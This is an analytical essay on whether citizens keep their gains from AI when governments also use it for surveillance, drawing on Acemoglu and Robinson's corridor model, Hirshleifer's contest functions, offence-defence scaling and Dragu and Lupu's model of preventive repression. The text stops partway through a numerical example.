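# Whether people still gain from AI when governments gain surveillance and counter-measures too

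## What is being asked and who disagrees

Private people, companies and governments now widely use artificial intelligence (AI) systems that read, write and reason, and all three are becoming more capable at roughly the same time. Political theorists have long asked whether people keep the gains from a technology once their government has it too, perhaps in a stronger version. With AI, this question matters most for surveillance, because watching a population requires reading and sorting a great deal of material, which AI does cheaply.

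Suppose a tenant wants to stop the demolition of her building and starts using a new AI model. With its help she gets through several hundred pages of planning documents in an evening, finds a rule the developer has broken, writes a leaflet in the four languages her neighbours speak, and sets up a website and a mailing list. At the same time, the city's police start using the same model to read every public post, leaflet and comment in the city and to list who is organising what. The police side of this example has real counterparts. *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* (Bernard, 2026) mentions tools under development for ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, to pick out people to deport.

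Is she better off than she was in February? She certainly knows more. It is harder to say whether she is more likely to save her building, because that depends on what the model does for the other side as well as what it does for her.

### Absolute gains and relative power

A non-zero-sum gain can leave all parties better off, because one party's gain is not another's loss. Most improvements in health, income and knowledge are of this kind. They are absolute gains, meaning that we can measure them for one person without comparing her to anyone else. If the tenant learns from the model that her cough needs an X-ray, she benefits, and she loses nothing if a police officer gets the same advice.

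Relative power is how likely one party is to prevail over another, and it cannot rise for both at once. If the tenant's chance of stopping the demolition goes from 30 to 40 per cent, the city's chance of carrying it out falls from 70 to 60. So the claim that AI empowers everybody can be true of absolute gains, while for relative power it is arithmetically impossible. (A fair amount of writing on AI and freedom slides from one sense to the other.)

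People's absolute gains from AI still depend partly on their relative power, because whoever prevails in politics sets taxes, decides what people may publish and can take much of what others have earned. If a model catches a patient's cancer early, she is better off even under a government that has become harder to oppose, but her income and access to information are less secure than before. The dispute is over how much relative power individuals will lose, if any, and how much of their absolute gains they will lose as a result.

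### Everyone, or a trusted few

George Hotz, the programmer who founded the driver-assistance company comma.ai and the AI company Tiny Corp, argues for making AI widely available. In a 2023 interview, transcribed in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for George Hotz*, he compares a future in which a small trusted group has powerful AI with one in which everybody has it, and says, "I am much less scared of the second future than the first."

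Hotz bases his view partly on the claim that good people outnumber bad ones, which he says anyone who believes in democracy already assumes. Giving AI to everybody therefore gives it to more good people than bad. Giving it to only a few risks choosing bad people, and he thinks the people who end up with power are usually bad. He also argues that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, works as a defence against itself. If an intelligence agency used a thousand automated accounts to try to change his opinions, a model on his own computer could recognise the campaign and filter it out, much as an ad blocker filters out advertisements. He does not call any of this safe, but he prefers anarchy to tyranny because anarchy leaves people a chance. He would respect someone who held that nobody should have such systems, but he rejects the view that only trusted authorities should have them.

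The filter is a good example for propaganda, which has to pass through its target's own screen, where the target's software can catch it. It is a poor example for surveillance, because the tenant's model cannot stop a street camera from recording her or delete the police's copy of her leaflet. The head count also treats every holder of AI as equal, although a state is one holder with a very large budget. Hotz comes close to granting this. When Fridman suggests that one gifted person could outdo the intelligence agencies, Hotz disagrees, saying that he can find flaws in web browsers but lacks the agencies' ability to exploit them slowly and steadily for five years. He takes this as a reason to decentralise power further, but it is at least as good a reason to doubt that equal access to models would produce equal power.

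Other writers expect the state to gain most. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, an essay on an online forum, warns that AI could give governments and elites more power while making them less dependent on the rest of the population. If that is right, the tenant faces both police who read her leaflets and city officials with less reason to care what she wants. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, starts from the premise that authoritarian actors already have a "power surplus" and concludes that even small advances in defensive tools are worth having. Schneier and Penney (2026), in *AI Surveillance and Social Progress*, expect AI-powered mass surveillance to suffocate democratic life if it goes ahead, but they treat it as a policy choice that voters can still refuse, for example through bans on facial recognition or limits on how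 long anyone may keep data.

Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, dispute the common assumption that autocracies benefit more from AI because no oversight holds them back. They argue that AI brings disruption and opportunity to every type of regime.

### The narrow corridor

Hotz and his opponents mostly argue about which single danger is worse. In their 2019 book *The Narrow Corridor*, the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson describe two ways a country can lose its liberty. People need a state strong enough to protect them from one another and a society organised enough to keep that state in check. As Acemoglu explains in MIT News' *The permanent struggle for liberty*, the state becomes despotic if society is too weak and cannot protect its citizens if society is too strong.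 Acemoglu and Robinson call these failures the "Despotic Leviathan" and the "Absent Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's name for the state. The corridor is the range between them, in which state and society are both strong and check each other.

Acemoglu and Robinson (2022), in *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?*, turn the idea into a mathematical model. An elite runs the state, which has capacity s. Society has capacity x, meaning its ability to organise and act together. Both numbers lie between 0 and 1, and both decay unless their owners keep investing. The two sides contest the country's whole income, and the elite wins if

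s ≥ x + σ

where σ is a random number that stands for luck and favours neither side on average. The elite's chance of winning is then H(s − x), where H is the cumulative distribution of σ, and society's chance is H(x − s). Only the gap between the capacities matters. If both sides add the same amount, neither side's chance moves at all.

What drives the model is the incentive to invest. A little extra capacity raises a side's chance of winning by h(s − x), the density of σ at the current gap, and Acemoglu and Robinson assume that h is highest when the gap is zero. Evenly matched rivals therefore have the most to gain from further effort, so both keep building. When one side is far ahead, extra effort changes little for either and both slacken. The model also makes capacity more expensive to build from a low base, which means that a side that has fallen far behind tends to fall further. Three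 stable outcomes follow:

| Outcome | Society's capacity (x) | State's capacity (s) | Historical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusive state | 1 | 1 | Switzerland |
| Despotic state | 0 | above a threshold, below 1 | Prussia |
| Weak state | above a threshold, below 1 | 0 | Montenegro |

Surprisingly, the state ends up stronger in the inclusive case than in the despotic one, because a despot has no rival to keep up with and stops building state power early.

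Acemoglu and Robinson call the joint growth of state and society the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. In an interview, Prospect's *James Robinson*, Robinson describes it as a race in which the two sides compete and more or less stand still. A review of their book, the Cato Institute's *Shackled Leviathan Keeps Roaming Growing*, notes that a country stays in the corridor only if the state and society both keep growing in power. In a speech, *Nobel Laureate*, Acemoglu (2024) gives two reasons why they can, and calls both fragile. The first is competition, since society builds up its own strength when it sees the state getting stronger. The second is trust, since people will let officials collect more taxes and more information if they are confident that no politician can misuse them.

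In the simplest version of Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the state and society gain nothing by building up their capacities at the same pace. The country's income is fixed, so each side still has a 50 per cent chance of winning the same prize, despite the effort both have made. They benefit only when income depends on the two capacities, because capable states provide courts and public services and organised societies cooperate better. In the corridor, then, both sides can gain while their relative power stays roughly equal.

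Two features of the model matter for AI. First, a sudden rise in state capacity can lift a country with a weak state into the corridor but push a balanced country out of it into despotism, so better tools for the police may have different effects in different countries. Second, x measures collective capacity, and the model treats society as a single player. If a million people each have an excellent assistant, they may be healthier and better informed but no better at acting together, in which case x barely changes. Acemoglu himself thinks autocratic governments are getting better at using AI to suppress demands for rights, although he adds that developers could take the technology in less repressive directions.

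### Failure in both directions

Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, apply the corridor to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that matches or exceeds people on all decision-making tasks. They fear both exits. AGI could give a state enough surveillance and control to stifle dissent. If it spreads faster among private people and groups than inside government, it could instead leave a state that can no longer govern. (Hammond on his own, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), leaned towards the second outcome for liberal countries.)

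Much of their argument depends on what the political scientist James C. Scott called legibility, the degree to which a state can see and measure what goes on in its territory. AI raises legibility, for instance by analysing camera feeds continuously, whereas officers today look through footage after someone reports a crime. But private individuals can also use AI to build synthetic identities or intricate financial structures that officials cannot follow, and billions of AI agents acting for their users would produce a volume of activity that is hard to monitor. Bullock and colleagues call this a "legibility arms race". Digital payments similarly exposed much of the cash economy to governments, while Bitcoin opened new routes for laundering money.

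Bullock and colleagues trace the effects on government through three channels. One is the discretion that agency officials have to judge individual cases. In 2022 the US road-safety regulator made Tesla recall driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. Human drivers often do the same, and traffic officers mostly let them. Once regulators can see every such stop, a law that was tolerable because it was leniently enforced becomes stricter in practice. Automation can also make enforcement fairer. The US tax authority audits poor claimants of one tax credit at a high rate partly because their returns are simple enough for its crude software, and Bullock and colleagues expect more capable systems to handle the complicated returns of the rich.

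The structure of bureaucracies is another channel. Some agencies already run on central software with hardly any officials who meet the public, and AGI could extend this arrangement across government. If the people at the top control the system and nobody has deliberately built in ways for others to influence it, very few people end up making the decisions. The remaining channel is democratic feedback, through which citizens tell a government what to do. Bullock and colleagues discuss "digital twins", simulations of individual citizens that could vote or comment on their behalf. These might give government far more information about people's preferences than an election every few years does. They might also misrepresent those preferences, give a manipulator one place to interfere, or leave citizens with no real part in politics.

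Bullock and colleagues treat gains by the state and gains by individuals as two risks to the same balance, so evidence for one does not refute the other. They do not estimate which risk is nearer, and their categories would fit a country moving toward either.

### Who holds what in late 2026

Etzioni, in *Does AI bolster or undercut democracy?*, suggests asking which is growing faster, power over AI or access to it. As of December 2026, access is wide. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters its developer has published, and the best of these trail the best public models by some months. The leading laboratories also have stronger models they have not released, which gives a few companies an advantage over citizens and most police forces. Governments can get special terms from these companies but can also end up in disputes with them. According to an opinion piece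 in The Washington Times (2026), Anthropic's model Claude was the only AI system in certain classified military environments when a dispute between the company and the US Defense Department became public in February.

With a lag of only some months, Hotz's second future would largely have arrived if models were all that mattered, but data and computing power matter too. The tenant's copy can read whatever is public, while the police can add their own records and whatever a court lets them demand from her phone company. One copy of a model is enough to read planning documents, but reading everything that a city writes takes a great many copies running at once. Hotz started Tiny Corp partly because he feared that the chip maker Nvidia would become a monopoly and that a government would then nationalise it.

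Governments also have legal force that citizens lack. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) sorts power into economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical kinds. A downloaded model gives the tenant more epistemic and narrative power, roughly what she can find out and how well she can tell it, but no authority to search an office or arrest anyone. If she proves that an official took a bribe, she still has to persuade a prosecutor to act, whereas the police can act on what they find about her. But their advantage also has a limit, which *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Lian, 2026) describes for autocracies. Even a regime that can see everything relies on enforcers who may shirk, defect or disobey.

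## What happens to a balance of power when rivals improve together

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, equal additions of capacity cancel out because the outcome depends on the difference between the state's capacity and society's. If the model used the ratio instead, equal additions would help the weaker side. So whether a balance of power survives when everybody gets better tools depends partly on how effort affects the chance of winning. Economists have two standard formulas for that relationship.

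### Two formulas for a contest

A contest function is a formula that turns two sides' efforts into each side's chance of prevailing. The usual one comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, who used it to study what people spend on winning favours from a government. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, applies it to wars, lawsuits, strikes and election campaigns as well. If the two sides put in efforts C₁ and C₂, the first side wins with probability

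p₁ = C₁ᵐ / (C₁ᵐ + C₂ᵐ)

A higher exponent m makes an advantage in effort more decisive. With m = 1 and efforts of 10 and 1, the stronger side wins with probability 10/11, or 91 per cent. If both sides become ten times as effective, their efforts are 100 and 10, and the probability is 100/110, still 91 per cent. With m = 3, the stronger side would win 99.9 per cent of the time, both before and after the improvement.

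Hirshleifer pointed out that economists had ignored an equally plausible alternative, in which the outcome depends on the difference between the efforts:

p₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(C₁ − C₂)))

Here k has the same role as m. With k = 0.1 and the same efforts of 10 and 1, the gap is 9 and the stronger side wins 71 per cent of the time. If both sides improve tenfold, the gap grows to 90 and the stronger side wins 99.99 per cent of the time. The weaker side has improved by the same factor as the stronger one, but its chance of winning has fallen from 29 per cent to about one in 8,000.

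"Improving equally" can also mean that both sides gain the same amount, and then the two formulas swap places:

| Efforts | Ratio form (m = 1) | Difference form (k = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 against 1 | 91% | 71% |
| Both multiplied by ten: 100 against 10 | 91% | 99.99% |
| Both increased by ten: 20 against 11 | 65% | 71% |

AI probably adds to capability in some ways and multiplies it in others. A free model that reads planning documents gives a tenant about as much as it gives the developer's lawyer, which is close to adding the same amount to both sides. Computing power is closer to a multiplier, because each side buys it out of its own budget. Wide access to AI helps the weaker side most if AI adds capability and the outcome depends on the ratio between the two sides' capabilities. It hurts the weaker side most if AI multiplies capability and the outcome depends on the difference between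 them.

Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to apply on a near-ideal battlefield, with no cover, full information and weapons that never lose effectiveness. The difference form suits contests in which the losing side has refuges, information is poor and the winner gets tired or distracted. A side that makes no effort loses everything under the ratio form if its opponent makes any, but it keeps a little under the difference form because finding and collecting the spoils takes the victor effort. In one of Hirshleifer's examples of the difference form, a side that values the prize at 100 gives up without a fight against one that values it at 400, and still keeps 6.7 per cent of the prize.

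Surveillance takes away refuges and improves information, and software does not get tired. If Hirshleifer is right about when each formula applies, better surveillance moves a contest towards the ratio form. The weaker side's chances then hold steady when both sides improve in proportion, but that side can no longer expect to keep anything after giving up.

The percentages above only show how the formulas behave. In *Economics of Conflict*, a survey of this research, Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007) knew of no empirical estimates of either formula. They explain that, with suitable assumptions about chance, the difference form results when luck adds to or subtracts from each side's effort, and the ratio form results when luck multiplies it.

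Evenly matched rivals can also lose from improving together, even though each keeps a 50 per cent chance of winning. Suppose two countries contest a prize worth V and each unit of effort costs 1. Under the ratio form, they can never both stay unarmed, because the first to make any effort raises its chance from 50 to 100 per cent. Under the difference form, the first unit of effort raises the chance by only about k/4, which is worth kV/4, so neither side gains by arming if kV/4 is at most 1. Hirshleifer's example has k = 0.04 and V = 100, which just meets this condition, so both countries stay unarmed and each expects 50. If both countries' weapons become twice as effective, k in effect doubles. The first unit of effort is then worth 2 and still costs 1, so the peace breaks down even though neither country has gained on the other.

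### Producing and fighting over the product

So far the prize has had a fixed size, but AI also raises what people can produce, and resources they use for fighting cannot be used for production. Hirshleifer built a model with both activities, and Garfinkel and Skaperdas solved the case of identical rivals.

Each rival has 100 units of resources, puts F of them into fighting and uses the rest to produce. All the output goes into one pool, and the winner takes the pool. Under the ratio form, the first rival expects to receive

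V₁ = F₁ᵐ / (F₁ᵐ + F₂ᵐ) × (200 − F₁ − F₂)

It chooses F₁ while taking F₂ as given. One more unit of fighting improves its chance of winning the whole pool. The same unit also makes the pool smaller by one, but this costs the rival something only if it wins. At the best choice of F₁ the two effects are equal. Identical rivals choose the same F, so each wins half the time and the pool is 2(100 − F). At that point an extra unit of fighting raises the chance of winning by m/(4F), which gives

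m/(4F) × 2(100 − F) = 1/2

This simplifies to m(100 − F) = F, and therefore

F = 100 × m/(1 + m)

Each rival expects half of what remains, or 100/(1 + m). At m = 1, each spends 50 on fighting and ends with 50.

If neither fought, each would have 100. Good intentions can't get them there, because when one holds back, the other gains by fighting more. For example, if both cut their fighting to 25, each would have 75. Either one could then raise its fighting to about 46 and expect to end up with 84, leaving the other with 46.

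Now suppose AI makes both rivals 50 per cent more capable, so that each has 150 units, and also raises m from 1 to 3. Each spends three quarters of its resources, 112.5 units, on fighting and keeps 37.5. Despite their better technology, neither has gained on the other, and both are a quarter poorer than before.

For a joint gain, growth has to outrun the rise in decisiveness. If capability grows by a factor g while decisiveness goes from m to m′, both rivals gain only if

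g > (1 + m′)/(1 + m)

In the example the right-hand side is 4/2 = 2, so AI would have had to more than double what each rival could do for both to gain. Growth of 50 per cent is enough as long as m′ stays below 2. With that growth and no change in m, each rival ends with 75. A technology that made fighting less decisive would leave both better off even without growth.

*The Paradox of Power* (Heley 2022), which restates Hirshleifer's model in code, keeps productivity (g) and decisiveness (m) as separate parameters. This separation is useful when thinking about AI. Forecasts that everyone will gain from AI are mostly about productivity, but the result depends just as much on decisiveness, which is far harder to observe.

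The decisiveness of fighting, m, matters even more when the rivals start out unequal. Hirshleifer (1991), in the original *The Paradox of Power*, observed that poorer contenders often gain ground on richer ones because they have good reason to put a larger share of their resources into fighting. The richer side pulls ahead only if fighting is decisive enough. If one rival has 140 units and the other 60, then at m = 1 both put 50 into fighting and each expects to end with 50, although the richer one does nine tenths of the producing. At m = 3 the poorer rival puts in all 60 units and the richer one about 73. The richer one then wins 64 per cent of the time and expects 43, against 24 for the poorer. Citizens who oppose a government nearly always start with less than it has, so they have more to fear from a rise in m than two equal states do.

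A high m can also end the rivalry. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), rivals without a common ruler can keep coexisting only if decisiveness (m) is low enough and their incomes stay above what they need to survive.

### Attack and defence as both sides grow

Hirshleifer's formulas treat the two sides alike, but in many contests one side attacks and the other defends. The offence-defence balance is how much an attacker must spend to overcome a given amount of defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that it changes with how much both sides spend, whereas writers on war often treat it as a fixed number for a given technology, such as three dollars of attack for every dollar of defence.

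They model an invasion across a border with, for example, ten points where the attacker might strike. One unit is the most troops that can usefully fight at one point. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads its force evenly, while the attacker masses its troops at a few points and loses two soldiers for every defender it meets there. Even when the two armies are equal, the result depends on their size. If each side has one unit, the attacker sends everything to a single point, meets a tenth of a unit and gets 0.8 units through. With two or three units each, 1.2 units get through, and with four each, 0.8 do. With five each, the defender has half a unit at every point and nothing gets through.

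Garfinkel and Dafoe use the term "offensive-then-defensive scaling" for cases where, as both sides invest more, the attacker benefits at first by exploiting gaps and the defender benefits later by closing them. The Maginot Line, France's chain of forts against Germany, did not extend along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and the German army exploited the gap in 1940. If both countries had been able to spend twice as much, France might well have done better.

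In their second model, the search for software flaws follows the same pattern. A zero-day is a flaw that an attacker knows about but the software's developers and users do not. Suppose a program has ten flaws, both sides find them at random, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. If each side finds one, the attacker has 0.9 usable flaws on average. That rises to 2.5 if each finds five, then falls back to 0.9 if each finds nine, and to zero once the defender has found all ten.

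Missiles are an exception. Suppose a ship fires two interceptors at every incoming missile and each interceptor has a 50 per cent chance of a hit. On average, a quarter of the missiles get through, whether that is 2 out of 8 or 20 out of 80, and the damage to the ship depends on the number rather than the percentage. The ship could prevent this only by filling the air with so many interceptors that no missile had a clear path to it. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is possible, since the interceptors would get in one another's way. Defensive drones might manage it, because they can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn.

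AI makes this kind of scaling more important because extra copies of a program cost so little. In *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, a shorter article on the same work, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) warn against assuming that a doubling on both sides cancels out. They are also cautious about forecasting. Before the First World War, most analysts failed to see how far machine guns and barbed wire had shifted the advantage to the defence.

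Garfinkel and Dafoe's reasoning carries over fairly well to police and dissidents, a case they do not discuss. People who want to organise without the police noticing look for gaps in surveillance, and the police have a limited number of officers to cover many cafés, group chats and print shops. While coverage is thin, better tools on both sides may mostly help the people looking for gaps. If software becomes cheap enough for the police to cover every channel, few gaps remain, and further improvement on both sides mostly helps the police.

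### Whether the balance changes at all

Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, found that past inventions have done very little to shift the balance between attack and defence. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet cyberattacks have neither died out nor overwhelmed the internet. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen almost as steeply without a noticeable change in biological attacks. Deaths in war per head of population varied widely from year to year between 1400 and 2013 but show almost no long-run trend, even though soldiers went from swords and horses to tanks and air strikes. Tabarrok suggests this is because every attacker is also a defender. Invaders have to hold what they conquer and hackers have to secure their own machines, so a tool that favours attack does not favour one party over another.

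Ben Stewart, replying to the essay, agreed that the offence-defence balance is a poor guide to what AI will do but rejected the essay's evidence for this. He argued that castles favoured defenders until cannon made them obsolete, and that machine guns and then tanks shifted the advantage again. He also thought war deaths were a bad measure of the balance, since governments change their plans when weapons change. Another reader pointed out that one person with a modern gun can kill far more people in a few minutes than anyone could before, regardless of how the balance between states has changed.

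Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, considers the question a crux because people's chance of defending themselves against a hostile AI system depends on it. A commenter on the post doubts the graph for a different reason. The wars of the 1600s were local and happened at different times, so the English Civil War could kill some 4.5 per cent of the population and barely show up in the world total, whereas the world wars involved much of the planet at once.

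Death tolls also depend on both how often wars happen and how large they are, and these can move in opposite directions. In the model from *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, states do best when defence has a strong advantage, because attacks are difficult and a small army is enough to deter them. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they must arm heavily and any wars are large. When attack has a strong advantage, wars are likely but tend to be smaller and quicker. A large shift in the balance could therefore leave the death toll roughly unchanged.

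A worldwide average also doesn't show who won. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from the AI company OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) recall that the marine chronometer let ships determine their longitude precisely, and that countries which had been safe from European navies soon became vulnerable to them. Steamships and quinine later extended Europe's military reach further. All of this happened during the centuries in which Tabarrok's graph shows no trend.

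Tabarrok's evidence is a good reason to distrust predictions that AI will let attackers win everywhere. It is much less relevant to individuals and governments, because his explanation requires each party to both attack and defend. The tenant has a mailing list to protect but no spying operation of her own, so a tool that makes spying easier doesn't help her. Even between states, adaptation has limits. A commenter on *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance* argues that rivals usually adjust to a new weapon, which reduces its effect on the overall balance, but that at a tipping point a small change can set off a much larger one.

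### Software flaws

*You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance*, an essay on AI and biotechnology, calls it a misconception that there is an offence-defence balance at all. The literature on cyber conflict at least gives good reason to doubt that there is a single balance. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that defenders have the advantage and nine that attackers do.

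Defenders design the networks where the fight takes place, and can monitor them and add resources to them. They can make their systems resilient, and they outnumber attackers. Attackers have to get through every layer of defence, need time, risk escalation and lack legitimacy. But attackers need to succeed only once, they choose the target, moment and goal, and targets are easy to find. Defenders also have to keep their systems running reliably, deal with more bureaucracy, and suffer from weaknesses that recur across many systems or spread between them.

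AI affects some of these arguments more than others. Defenders have weeks to notice an attack that takes weeks, but they lose most of that protection when an AI agent does the same work in an hour. Using an agent doesn't make the attack legitimate, however, and a bank can still hire guards and share information openly, which a criminal gang cannot do. Lohn lists 44 ways he expects AI to change cyber conflict and concludes that no single answer covers them all. The answer also depends on who is fighting. Large banks can pay skilled teams to watch their networks around the clock, but small organisations cannot, even though they may face some of the same attackers.

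In 2019, Garfinkel and Dafoe wrote that people still consistently found flaws that automated tools missed. By February 2026, Pruet and colleagues used cybersecurity as their example of a narrow field in which AI improves exceptionally fast. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, when both sides get better tools for finding flaws, attackers benefit at first. Defenders gain the advantage once they can find most of the flaws in their systems, and find them faster than programmers introduce new ones. Defenders also benefit if both sides find the same flaws, which seems more likely when they run similar models than when individual experts search by hand.

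The weak point is the assumption that defenders fix every flaw they find. A hospital that depends on old software and machines it cannot switch off may need months to act on a complete list of its flaws, while an attacker with the same list can use it immediately. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) makes a similar point about AI in general. Exploiting one weakness usually takes less coordination than protecting everything, and people with little technical knowledge or poor internet access may be unable to use defensive tools. Equal progress in finding flaws could therefore make the best-run organisations safer and everyone else less safe.

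### Submarines and nuclear deterrence

Two nuclear powers can deter each other without having equal forces. Each needs only enough surviving weapons to strike back after an attack. For this, three NATO countries and Russia rely on ballistic missile submarines, which are very hard to find.

Pruet and colleagues ask what would happen if, by 2030, AI made undersea sensing advance ten times faster, so that a decade brought a century of progress at the old rate. Before the last of the United States' twelve planned Columbia-class submarines first went on patrol, sensing technology would already be fifty years beyond what the submarine's planners could have expected at the end of its service life.

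A submarine's metal hull slightly disturbs the magnetic field around it. Researchers are trying to use AI to separate these disturbances from background noise and combine them with other signals. Superconductors make exceptionally sensitive magnetic sensors, but they need extreme cold, so they are hard to deploy at sea. AI is beginning to help search for materials that superconduct at higher temperatures, and such materials could make large networks of these sensors practical. When Pruet and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed a breakthrough.

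Some simple arithmetic shows why a gradual improvement in sensors could have a sudden effect. Suppose that a country has ten submarines at sea, that one survivor is enough to strike back, and that a rival has the same independent chance of finding each. If the chance is 50 per cent, the rival finds all ten about once in a thousand attempts. At 90 per cent it finds them all about a third of the time, and at 99 per cent nine times out of ten. Deterrence hardly weakens through most of the technical progress and then gives way near the end. (A real breakthrough would probably expose many submarines together, which would make the change more abrupt.)

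If both countries get the new sensors at the same time, their relative power stays the same, but both are less safe in absolute terms. Each now has a reason to fire before it loses its weapons, so neither can still be sure that the other would not dare to attack.

This is a scenario, and the factor of ten is an assumption. Pruet and colleagues also quote researchers who think AI might slow science, because better predictions from wrong theories could keep those theories in use longer. Faster science would help people hide submarines as well as find them. One advantage for the searchers is that a navy keeps a hull for decades but can replace a sensor or its software much sooner.

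Pruet and colleagues see a similar danger in the race to build AI itself. A country that has fallen behind can wait, or it can try to cripple its rival's AI programme. If AI improves steadily as countries add computing power, the lagging country has time to respond, so it loses little by waiting and would lose a lot by attacking. If AI improves in jumps and the leader might suddenly gain a decisive advantage, attacking early looks more attractive. Fear of such a jump may be enough to prompt an attack, so Pruet and colleagues want AI companies to help governments understand which kind of progress to expect.

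### The people inside the states

If deterrence holds and no state gains on any other, the people living in those states benefit enormously because they do not die in a war. They could still lose their other gains from AI, and models of such a balance do not show whether they would, because they treat each country as one player. Garfinkel and Skaperdas state this assumption explicitly, and their basic models leave out every problem of how a group acts together. In the worked example with m = 3, each country spends 112.5 of its 150 units on fighting. A real government would have to raise those units from its population, and the model leaves out whether the population agreed.

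Rival states can be evenly matched however much each represses its own citizens. The United States and the Soviet Union deterred each other for decades while the Soviet government imprisoned its critics. Garfinkel and Skaperdas suggest that peace at home may even work against peace abroad. In the research they survey, traditional hierarchical rule tends to reduce conflict within a territory and shift it to a more organised level, where autocratic rulers fight one another.

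Competition between states can also leave their own citizens less safe. Governments are believed to stockpile zero-days for use against foreign targets, but keeping a flaw secret also leaves their own citizens' computers exposed. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on Iran's Natanz nuclear site, used four previously unknown flaws in Windows, which ordinary people also use. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's example with ten flaws, suppose foreign attackers and defenders find five each, and a government agency contributes two of the defenders' five. If the agency keeps its two for its own attacks, leaving only three to be patched, the foreign attackers can expect to have 3.5 usable flaws instead of 2.5.

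States can also use the tools they build to understand their rivals on their own citizens. Pruet and colleagues expect AI to infer secrets from unprotected information, and perhaps to approximate what officials said in a closed meeting from their usual behaviour. A system that can do this to a foreign cabinet can also do it to a tenants' association, which has no counter-intelligence service to protect it. The current and former security officials and other experts whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed raised this danger, and their concerns included pervasive surveillance, the suppression of dissent and the use of manipulated information to drive a population to war.

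Foreign rivalry has sometimes helped ordinary people. A government that needs soldiers, taxes and engineers to keep up with its neighbours has a reason to keep its people healthy, educated and fairly willing to cooperate. That reason weakens if AI can do more of their work.

Whether people keep their gains therefore depends on a second contest, between each government and its own population. The simple formulas fit this contest less well, partly because they assume that both sides choose their efforts at the same time. But a government can act before its opponents have organised, a situation that the political scientists Tiberiu Dragu and Yonatan Lupu have modelled.

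## Why cheaper protest and cheaper repression do not cancel out

Governments that fear protests often use preventive repression, which aims to stop opponents from organising before any protest takes place. Police may monitor likely opponents, censor their messages, or keep them from meeting and raising money. These measures are usually less violent than firing on a crowd, and they attract less attention.

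Dragu and Lupu (2020), in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, modelled preventive repression in authoritarian states. They start from the observation that digital technology helps both sides. A mobile phone lets activists find one another, and it lets the police find the activists. These two effects cancel in a contest that depends on the ratio of the two sides' efforts, but they generally don't in their model, because the two sides react to each other in opposite ways.

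### The model

A government chooses r, its effort at preventive repression, and an opposition group chooses p, its effort at organising. S(r) is the probability that the government stops the group from organising at all. If the group escapes that, G(p) is the probability that it brings the government down. Both probabilities rise with effort. The government therefore falls with probability

[1 − S(r)] G(p)

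The government gets 1 if it stays in power and 0 if it falls, and the opposition gets the reverse. Each side subtracts the cost of its own effort. Each extra unit of effort costs more than the one before, but a higher level of technology, t, makes extra effort cheaper for both sides. Each side chooses its effort without seeing the other's.

The government adds repression until one more unit would cost as much as it gains. That unit raises the chance of stopping the group by S′(r), and stopping the group is worth G(p), the chance that it would otherwise have won. At the government's best choice, then,

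S′(r) G(p) = marginal cost of repression

and at the opposition's best choice, by the same reasoning,

G′(p) [1 − S(r)] = marginal cost of organising

A stronger opposition increases the left side of the government's equation, because a promising group is worth watching and a hopeless one isn't. The government therefore responds to more organising with more repression. More repression reduces the left side of the opposition's equation, so the opposition organises less. An organiser has little reason to spend her evenings on a group that she expects the police to close before its first meeting.

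Dragu and Lupu prove that there is exactly one pair of effort levels at which neither side would gain by changing its own. If technology makes both organising and repression easier, repression always rises (Proposition 2), because the government can repress more easily and also expects more trouble from opponents who are better able to organise. The government therefore becomes more likely to stop the group before it has organised (Proposition 3).

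The opposition may organise more, because technology has made organising easier, or less, because it expects more repression. Dragu and Lupu call this deterrent a chilling effect. The opposition organises less if the extra repression reduces the expected return from organising by more than the technology reduces the resources needed. In that case the government is certainly better off, because repression takes fewer resources and the opposition is weaker. If the opposition organises more, the government gains only if the resources it saves on repression outweigh the added danger (Proposition 4).

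Some tools help only the opposition. Dragu and Lupu suggest that a new messaging app might be one, if it makes organising easier without giving the police anything beyond the access to phone networks they already had. Repression rises even then, and so does the chance that the government stops the group early, because the government expects more organising and prepares for it (Proposition 5). The government is still worse off than before and would rather keep the tool out (Proposition 6). These results and those for tools that help only the government fit in a small table:

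| Technology lowers the cost of | Repression | Organising | Chance that the government falls | Government's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | rises | rises or falls | rises or falls | rises or falls |
| Organising only | rises | rises | rises or falls | falls |
| Repression only | rises | falls | falls | rises |

Repression rises in every row. In this model, someone who mainly wants to be left alone is worse off with any technology that either side can use in the struggle, whichever side wins.

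### An example with numbers

The simplest version sets S(r) = r and G(p) = p, so that effort and probability are the same number. Let repression cost c·r²/2 and organising cost k·p²/2. The two conditions above become

p = c·r and 1 − r = k·p

and solving them together gives

r = 1/(kc + 1) and p = c/(kc + 1)

Now let technology make both activities cheaper at the same rate, halving c and k at each step:

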